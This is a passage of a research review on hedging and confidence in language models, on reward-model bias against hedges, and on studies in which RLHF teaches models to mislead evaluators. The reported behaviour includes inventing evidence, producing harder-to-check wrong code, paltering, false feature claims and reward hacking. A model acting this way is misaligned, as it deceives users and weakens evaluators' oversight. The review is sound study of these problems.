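Readers usually care more about whether an answer is right than about how confident the model is. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design a year earlier, but scored each hedge by the accuracy of the answers that contained it. If 80 of 100 answers with "fairly certain" are right, the hedge scores 80%. Across seven models and seven datasets, these scores were off by an average of 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 18 points on other datasets. The ranking of hedges by accuracy also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Strong expressions of doubt seldom meant that an answer was almost certainly wrong. In only 4 of the 49 model-dataset pairs did any reasonably common hedge have an accuracy below 10%.

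One study measures confidence and the other accuracy, but both show that the meaning of a hedge changes from task to task. This is probably because harder tasks lower both confidence and accuracy while the model keeps using the same words.

Liu, Zong and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. These numbers were off by 17 points on average, so hedges did about as well as numbers on unfamiliar datasets. Hedges did better on familiar datasets, but the comparison favored them. The researchers had already measured how accurate answers with each hedge were on similar questions, while they used the stated numbers without adjusting them.

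In both studies the models hedged because they were prompted to, and spontaneous hedges might be more meaningful. The best evidence comes from *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which measured hedging without that instruction. Models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. Spontaneous hedges therefore carry some information, but they miss most errors. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, which is the main reason the AUROC was only 0.56.

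*Wrong with Confidence* also included questions that omitted their subject, so a model had to guess it. The models got 52% of these questions wrong. They hedged on 27% of those wrong answers, compared with 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance. On right answers, they hedged 16% of the time, compared with 8% for complete questions. Having to guess may make a model somewhat more likely to hedge, but at least as much when the guess is right as when it is wrong.

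### Other ways of estimating confidence

All the results on faithfulness and MIC depend on confidence estimated by sampling, which can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a "self-consistent error". If the model stated one without hedging, the statement would count as perfectly faithful.

Reasoning seems to make repeated errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using nearly 75,000 samples. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. Liu and Cohan switched reasoning off wherever they could, so their values may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

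Other estimates of confidence can lead to a different verdict. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, rated how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded and compared the ratings with three estimates:

- Token probabilities: how strongly the model favoured a few possible next words over the rest.
- Hidden states: the probabilities of the words in each step, weighted by how the model's hidden states link it to the step before, and combined with its confidence in earlier steps.
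- Sampling: the share of ten new continuations, each starting from the same point in the trace, that were consistent with the original step.

For whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from sampling. The wording of a trace is therefore a fairly good guide to the model's confidence by the first measure but nearly useless by the second. Which model was more faithful also depended on the estimate. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B with token probabilities (0.78 vs. 0.76) and hidden states (0.77 vs. 0.73), but slightly lower with sampling (0.66 vs. 0.67).

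Both extremes are questionable. Token probabilities come from the same words that the judge rates, and a phrase like "Wait, maybe" could lower both the probabilities and the decisiveness rating because it leaves open what comes next. Sampling may err the other way. A proof can often continue in several valid ways, so a new continuation may differ from the original step even if the model is confident in both. Gani and colleagues conclude that no single estimate is enough. Sampling is easier to defend for short factual answers, since a person can't have two birthplaces.

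### How the prompt changes hedging

Prompts strongly affect how much models hedge, regardless of the models' knowledge. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) gave three small models 100 questions, each in three versions. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one demanded "a straight answer". A judge model scored the hedging in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

| Questions | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
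|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Facts | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The factual questions were easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, so the models presumably had little doubt about them, but they still hedged when the prompt invited it. One reply gave the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C and added that this can change with atmospheric pressure. The experiment was small, with one run per combination, and didn't check whether the replies were right. It therefore doesn't show whether a demand for a straight answer also removes hedges that would have marked real errors. Still, the presence or absence of hedges is clearly weaker evidence of a model's confidence when the user has asked for caveats or forbidden them.

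Asking a model to express uncertainty matters much more than how the request is worded. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the faithfulness test on 16 models and 10 datasets, with no request and with four differently worded requests. Without a request, most scores were close to 0.5 or below. A request raised them by up to 0.2, and all four versions helped about equally. A general increase in hedging would produce this pattern, because any request that makes a model hedge moves it away from constant certainty. Twelve more elaborate strategies, including worked examples and permission to use filler words, added at most 0.08 to any model's average.

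*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default and improved only with explicit prompting or fine-tuning. But a prompt can improve the match with human usage while also making hedges less distinct. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, which had raised faithfulness scores in earlier work. The MICs of different hedges moved closer together in all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, their spread relative to the average fell from 0.29 to 0.13. When Gani and colleagues tried similar prompts on reasoning models, accuracy rose but faithfulness stayed about the same.

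A request to hedge can also change the answer itself. In an example from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, a model named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress* under the ordinary prompt. When the prompt told it to hedge and included a few examples, it wrote that the screenwriter was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". Comparing responses across prompts therefore doesn't isolate the effect on tone.

### Before and after preference training

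All 13 models in Liu and Cohan's study had been through preference training, so the study can't show whether that training made their hedges less consistent. *MetaFaith* offers some evidence, because it includes three models without preference training: two base models and a version of Tulu 3 that had only been through SFT. For each of the paper's 16 models, Liu, Yona and colleagues measured whether it sounded less decisive on datasets where its sampled confidence was lower. The correlation was clearly above zero only for the Llama-3.1-8B base model (0.65) and the SFT version of Tulu 3 (0.40). For the third model without preference training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it was 0.14.

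The correlation also disappeared in later versions of the same models. It was −0.09 for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. In Tulu 3, it dropped from 0.40 to −0.08 after DPO and was 0.14 after the final stage, RLVR. This pattern is consistent with preference training weakening the link between wording and confidence. But the correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so they can't show whether hedges had appeared in the doubtful sentences within each dataset.

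The faithfulness scores are weak evidence for the opposite. With the best request for each dataset, Tulu 3 averaged 0.52 after SFT, 0.53 after DPO and 0.55 after RLVR, and both base models scored lower than their post-trained versions. Liu, Yona and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow a request to express uncertainty. That could be true even if the link between hedging and confidence had weakened. A model that follows the request more readily will hedge more often, which can raise the score even if the extra hedges don't fall on the claims in which the model has low confidence.

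## How raters and reward models score hedged answers

The correlations in *MetaFaith* suggest that preference training weakens the link between hedging and confidence, but they don't show why. One possible reason is that raters see only the text of an answer, not the model's confidence, so they may mark an answer down for sounding unsure even when the doubt is justified. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss of hedges in finished models to a reward model and the human judgments it was trained on.

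They first gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a strengthener. They then tried 48 other prompts, most of them requests for the models to express their certainty. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of these answers and hedges in 14%. The wording was some guide to accuracy, since 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with 47% of the answers with a strengthener. Random guesses would have been wrong 75% of the time.

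To find where the preference for strengtheners came from, Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to earlier versions of some of the models. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between the base and chat models.

Only the GPT-3 results separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT, because the Llama 2 chat models had been through both. The reversal didn't appear in the smallest Llama 2 chat model or in Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, both of which still hedged more often than they used strengtheners. The comparison also counts hedges without checking whether they fell on wrong answers, so it shows that hedges became rarer relative to strengtheners but not whether they became less informative.

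### One reward model and its training data

Zhou and colleagues next tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses built on 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's". Plain statements had a mean score of 4.03, responses with a strengthener 0.82 and hedged responses −1.86. The reward model therefore scored expressions of doubt lowest, but it also scored plain statements above expressions of certainty.

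Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater will choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

By this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged responses means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

The bias in the training data is far weaker. Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets behind the reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Even if that means they won only 45.5% of the time, the formula gives a gap of just 0.18. Part of the discrepancy may come from the test, because a hedge makes up most of the text in an answer about a capital city but is only a small part of what a rater judges in a long summary or conversation.

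It isn't clear that the raters disliked hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged about twice as often on wrong answers as on right ones. If the same was true of the texts in these datasets, even a rater who cared only about accuracy would have rejected hedged texts more often than unhedged ones.

An experiment that deliberately varied tone provides better evidence on raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five models to write either cautiously or assertively. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses, another marked errors in them, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

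Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault. So the correlation probably overstates how much raters dislike a hedge in an otherwise identical answer.

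People seem to ignore hedges when they can check the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave human judges a reference answer and asked them whether a model's answer was correct. Their verdicts were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The test used only 100 questions, but it suggests that tone influences raters mainly when they don't know the correct answer.

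### How people read a missing hedge

Zhou and colleagues also measured how people respond to hedges. They showed 25 participants questions about obscure capitals, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's response. Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent 89% of the time when the response opened with a strengthener, 86% of the time when it opened as a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it opened with a hedge.

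A plain statement thus had almost the same effect as "I'm sure". If preference training removes a hedge, readers will assume the model is certain, rather than that its confidence is unknown.

The figure for hedges is so low partly because most of them expressed strong doubt. Participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, but on "I think it's" 44% and "I believe it's" 64% of the time. A milder hedge would therefore reduce readers' trust in a model much less.

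In a second experiment, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each and saw after every round whether Marvin had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up instead.

- For the first group, Marvin used strengtheners on right answers and hedges on wrong ones. The participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.
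- For the second group, Marvin also gave five wrong answers with a strengthener in the first 20 rounds. The participants were correct 76% of the time in the unreliable rounds, and only 86% of the time later, when Marvin's wording was reliable again.
- For the third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. The participants were correct 66% of the time in the unreliable rounds but 98% of the time later.

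Misplaced doubt hurt people's performance at first, but they recovered. After misplaced certainty, they kept making mistakes and became more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The scores probably overstate performance somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing 20% of participants. All the participants lived in the United States, and all the questions were about capitals they were unlikely to know. People who know something about a subject may depend less on tone.

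### Newer reward models

Zhou and colleagues tested a 2023 reward model only on answers about capital cities. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and four newer ones, three of them from the Skywork family. Their questions came from four collections covering mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

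The first column of numbers below shows how much less often each reward model ranked the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer contained a hedge. The other two columns show how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one on mathematics problems, first with right answers of about 170 words and then with right answers of about 480.

| Reward model | Loss from hedging (points) | Short right answer | Long right answer |
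|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 50% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 79% | 68% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 85% | 71% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 81% | 56% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 75% | 68% |

The bias against hedges clearly persists in newer reward models. Hedges reduced the old model's accuracy the least of the five, partly because it had less accuracy to lose. Even without hedges, it ranked short right answers above wrong ones only half the time on the mathematics problems. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and collection tested, a plain wrong answer usually scored higher than a hedged right one. When both answers were wrong, the plain version usually scored higher in 19 of the 20.

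Reward models are similarly biased toward high numerical confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response.

The bias against hedges seems fairly simple to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's hidden states for hedged answers and for plain ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Before computing each score, they subtracted the hidden state's component along that direction. The loss from hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

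After the correction, the reward models still tended to score plain answers higher when they had ranked the right answer correctly, but they tended to score hedged answers higher when they had not. Their scores therefore contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, which the general penalty had hidden. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so we don't know whether its hedges would become more informative.

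### AI judges

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that judges which answer is better. If people ignore hedges when they have a reference answer, an AI judge with the same reference might too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested this by adding hedges to GPT-4's answers without changing their content.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged |
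|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 48% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% |

Most of the judges accepted fewer right answers when the answers contained hedges, though GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more. The effect also depended on which system wrote the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 points on GPT-4's answers but only about 7 on answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

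The bias can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models, so that the weaker one wins. With Llama-3-70B as the judge and no reference answer, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%.

Biased judges also make hedges look like a better sign of error than they are. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and it hedges on a quarter of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, so that a hedge carries no information about error. If GPT-4o marked the answers with the error rates it had on GPT-4's answers, 51% of the hedged answers would count as wrong, compared with 37% of the others. The apparent likelihood ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1. Scoring by word overlap can create a false link between length and error in the same way. Studies of hedging therefore need to check whether their judge treats hedged and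 plain answers alike.

### Long and vague answers

A reward that penalises hedges may still favour other cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer long or vague answers more than people do. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they then compared the reward models' scores on 100 pairs with the majority verdict of three people. All four reward models were trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

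The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. The newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' test seem to behave differently, since all four did worse when the right answer was long. Their developers had tried to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. But the two tests aren't directly comparable, because one used everyday questions and the other used mathematics problems. So preference training may lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the reward model.

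A vague answer in this test mentions many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. One example is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." In the specific version, exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs, and their choice differed from the human majority's in more than half. Three commercial models that served as judges also favoured vagueness more than people did. The researchers made the human judgments for this feature themselves, because the questions were mostly about research on language processing and needed expert knowledge.

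Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements do well because they are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalised them less in the training data. Hedged claims are also harder to prove false, but they draw attention to the doubt, while vague statements can sound authoritative.

Preference training may therefore remove explicit doubt and add vagueness. If so, a model that doesn't know a detail might stop writing "I think it was 1961" and instead write a confident paragraph about the period. That would be worse for readers, who would probably trust the paragraph. But this is an inference from how reward models score finished texts, since neither paper trained a language model and measured explicit doubt and vagueness before and after. Breadth without detail also differs from a coarse but useful answer, such as a year instead of a full date.

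Training can also reduce reward models' preference for vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues made 1,000 new training pairs in which the rejected response was a vague rewrite. After training on them, the rate at which the reward models preferred vague answers fell by about 30 points, and the rate at which they disagreed with people fell by about 23 points. Their scores on a general test hardly changed.

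### The effect on a cue

The effect of a biased reward on hedging can be worked out under simple assumptions. In a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective of RLHF:

maximise: average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before this training. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the two models have moved apart, and β sets the penalty for moving. For each question, the best possible solution is

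π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take two versions of the same answer, one hedged and one plain, and let *d* be the reward of the hedged version minus that of the plain one. Dividing one probability by the other cancels *Z*(*x*) and leaves

new odds of hedging = old odds of hedging × exp(*d* ÷ β)

Suppose that before training the model hedges on 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, as in the worked example at the start. These are odds of 1 and 1/9. If *d*/β is −2, training multiplies both by exp(−2), or 0.135. The odds become 0.135 and 0.015, which are rates of 11.9% and 1.5%. If *d*/β is +2, it multiplies both by 7.4. With 40 wrong answers in every 100, the results are:

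| | *d*/β = −2 | Before training | *d*/β = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on wrong answers | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| Hedges on right answers | 1.5% | 10% | 45.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 84% | 77% | 57% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 37% | 27% | 13% |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

A penalty on hedging makes each remaining hedge a stronger sign of error, but it makes hedging less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. The share of hedged answers that are wrong rises from 77% to 84%, while fewer than 6% of all answers still have a hedge. Most wrong answers now look the same as right ones, so the AUROC drops to 0.55, a decline that someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss. Readers who trust unhedged answers would also be wrong more often, since 37% of those answers are false.

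Rewarding hedging has the opposite effect. Nearly half of the right answers then contain a hedge, so a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, but the absence of one becomes stronger evidence that it is right. Unhedged answers are 4.6 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, up from 1.8 times before training. The AUROC barely changes, so hedging remains about as useful a cue as before, provided readers learn to look for answers without hedges.

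*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used such a reward to train a model to describe images. A judge compared the claims in the model's descriptions, and the researchers added a penalty in case the model learned to score well by hedging systematically. Each hedge beyond a quota, which grew with the length of the description, cut the reward by about 10%.

The calculation describes the end point of training, which real models may never reach. With the scores from OpenAssistant's reward model and β = 1, *d*/β would be −5.9, and a model that had hedged on half of its wrong answers would end up hedging on only 0.3% of them. Current models hedge on far more of their errors than that, perhaps because their rewards are less extreme or because their training stops well short of the end point.

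The calculation also assumes that the reward does not depend on correctness, so that *d* is the same for right and wrong answers. This seems close to true for some reward models. On exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher for about 98% of wrong answers and at least as large a share of right ones. For other models, the assumption is clearly false. On general knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher for 63% of wrong answers, but scored the plain version higher for 85% of the right answers that it had ranked correctly. These figures show only which version scored higher, while *d* also depends on how much higher it scored.

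Developers can also try to build correctness into the reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, has an AI judge rate whether a text's confidence matches its correctness. If such a reward gave a *d*/β of +1 on wrong answers and −1 on right ones, the model in the example would hedge on 73% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones, and the AUROC would rise to 0.85.

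That figure is a best case, because the formula assumes the model can learn the right tone for each question separately. On new questions, the model would have to recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A judge that doesn't know the answer has a similar problem, and may rely on tone instead.

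## Models trained on human approval that sound right when wrong

Training against a reward model that penalises hedges should make a language model sound more certain. It might also teach the model to make wrong answers look well supported, with quotations, figures or a firm recommendation. This false support would be worse for readers than a missing hedge, because those who looked for evidence would find something that resembled it.

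Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge models' answers before and after RLHF on two tasks:

- Reading comprehension: each question had two possible answers and concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose an answer and argued for it.
- Programming: the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

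Both models had seven billion parameters and had already been through SFT. For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers to their own questions. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

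The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had the passage and three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
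| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later analysis of unstable rewards. The last row of the table covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in which questions they missed can't explain the increase. With the specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

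These figures also show where the extra approval came from. An evaluator's error is either a wrong answer approved or a right answer rejected, so

change in approval + change in error rate = 2 × change in wrong answers approved + change in accuracy

where every term is a share of all answers. With the general reward, the left side is 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8 and accuracy changed by −1.8, so approved wrong answers rose by 9.3 points. They account for almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. The same is true for programming if accuracy stayed constant.

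### How the errors became harder to spot

In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of the made-up economic statistics supporting it. In that example, the arguments from before and after RLHF both contained "I think", so RLHF made the error more convincing without removing the hedge.

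The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, which made them harder to read. The model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some of its wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, including one that passed only 27% of the full test set.

The evaluators seem to have been just as careful with the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose, and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less.

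Still, three minutes is too short for most people to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators had to rely partly on how the argument sounded. With more time, they would probably have caught some of the inventions. Wen and colleagues argue that hurried judgments are realistic, since much of the feedback developers collect comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it.

### A failed replication

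The reading experiment has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that, during training, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The language model saw only the beginning, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, but it could still become more persuasive.

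When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. But they also found that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, so its arguments mostly defended an answer it would have given to any question.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because people often can't check long texts either. But their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as a standard form of RLHF.

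The replication greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF raises approval without raising accuracy. It provides less evidence about whether the remaining errors become more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and people might accept those answers more readily than the errors of a model without RLHF.

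It's also unclear how much of the original result the missing text explains. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They count a model as exploiting the reward only if its accuracy falls as the reward rises. That definition does not cover a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

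Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain part of the loss of readability.

Despite these flaws, the reading experiment shows that the model learned to supply false evidence when it didn't have the answer and whoever rewarded it couldn't check.

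### Four forms of bullshit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for misleading features in the text itself. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth, and they measure four forms:

- Empty rhetoric: fluent text without substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Weasel words: vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help".
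- Paltering: true statements that mislead by omission, such as describing a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks.
- Unverified claims: confident assertions without evidence.

Empty rhetoric and weasel words are forms of vagueness. Empty rhetoric resembles the vague answers that reward models preferred in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. Weasel words overlap with hedges, since the labelling instructions list "might" and "could" alongside "some" and "many". Paltering and unverified claims can be quite specific, so a reader who looks for vagueness may miss them.

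A language model, o3-mini, labelled the responses. To check its labels, Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people each judge one response for one form. People barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The model's labels matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but the counts are clearly rough, especially for weasel words.

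The trained models came from an earlier experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B acted as shopping assistants with access to each product's features, while the customer had access to at most the price. A larger language model played the customer and provided the feedback for RLHF in place of a human. It rated the conversation before it was told whether the product met the customer's needs.

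*Machine Bullshit* used shopping questions, requests for advice from assistants in 100 other roles, and political questions to compare the models before and after this training. The table shows the increase in the share of responses containing each form, apparently in percentage points. Ranges appear where the paper's text and chart differ slightly.

| | Shopping | Other roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
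| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 7.7–9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.3–9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.4–7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 7.7–9.4 | 4.2 |

All four forms increased on every subject, but much more on shopping, the only subject covered in training. On shopping questions, the two forms that can mislead without being vague increased most.

One of the examples suggests that the increase in weasel words is not evidence that RLHF makes models express more doubt. A customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, a display feature that the product data didn't mention. Before RLHF, the model replied that it had no information on this. Afterwards, it wrote that two of them "are likely to have HDR capability". The hedged answer is more misleading than the earlier one because it implies that the model has some reason to favour those two.

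### Claims about unknown features

Liang and colleagues tested how common this is with 3,600 shopping scenarios. The customer asked for a feature, and the product data stated that the cheapest product had it, stated that it lacked it, or left it unspecified. A language model then classified what the assistant had claimed about that product. The results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF were:

| Product data | Claimed the feature | Expressed uncertainty |
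|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

Here RLHF removed signs of doubt and added false signs of knowledge. When the data did not specify whether the product had the feature, the model's usual answer before RLHF was that this was unspecified, but its usual answer afterward was that the product had the feature.

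The three cases were equally common, so the table also shows how far a customer can rely on each kind of answer. Before training, the product data supported 73% of the claims that a product had the feature. Afterwards, it supported only 39%, barely more than the 33% that a model would get by always claiming it. Expressions of uncertainty stayed almost as reliable, with 64% appropriate before training and 57% after, but they became rare, as one would expect from a reward that penalises doubt.

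Vagueness also stopped being a useful warning of a bad purchase after RLHF. Liang and colleagues estimated how each form of bullshit related to the quality of the customer's purchase, scored from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Before RLHF, weasel words were associated with a score 0.15 lower. Afterwards, they had no clear association with the score (+0.04). Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower after it. To detect paltering, a customer would have needed to notice what the assistant left out, which the wording of the answer doesn't reveal.

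### Judges who can check

*RLHS* also describes an experiment in which the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and the quality of purchases both rose with these delayed ratings, whereas with immediate ratings satisfaction had risen while quality fell. When the customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had it, while the model trained on delayed ratings replied that none did.

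This fits the replication by Chandna and colleagues, in which accuracy improved once the reward model was given the passage. False signs of knowledge therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the rater or reward model can check the answer. That probably varies by question, since a rater can easily check the name of a capital city but not a long legal argument.

All the trained models in these experiments had seven or eight billion parameters, and their RLHF used only about 2,000 to 10,000 examples on narrow tasks. Larger models may earn approval more easily by being right, but they may also be better at inventing evidence. In the clearest case from a commercial model, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). So training on approval can distort a large model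 too, but this case doesn't show that the model's factual errors became more convincing.

### Whether the model registers the error

A model can make a persuasive error without being aware of it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that rewarding confident answers is enough to make a model assert things by default. In the reading experiment, the model usually lacked the text it needed, so it probably had no better answer to conceal.

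The shopping assistant did have the product data. To test whether its claims reflected that data, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether a product had the feature and took the probability of "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

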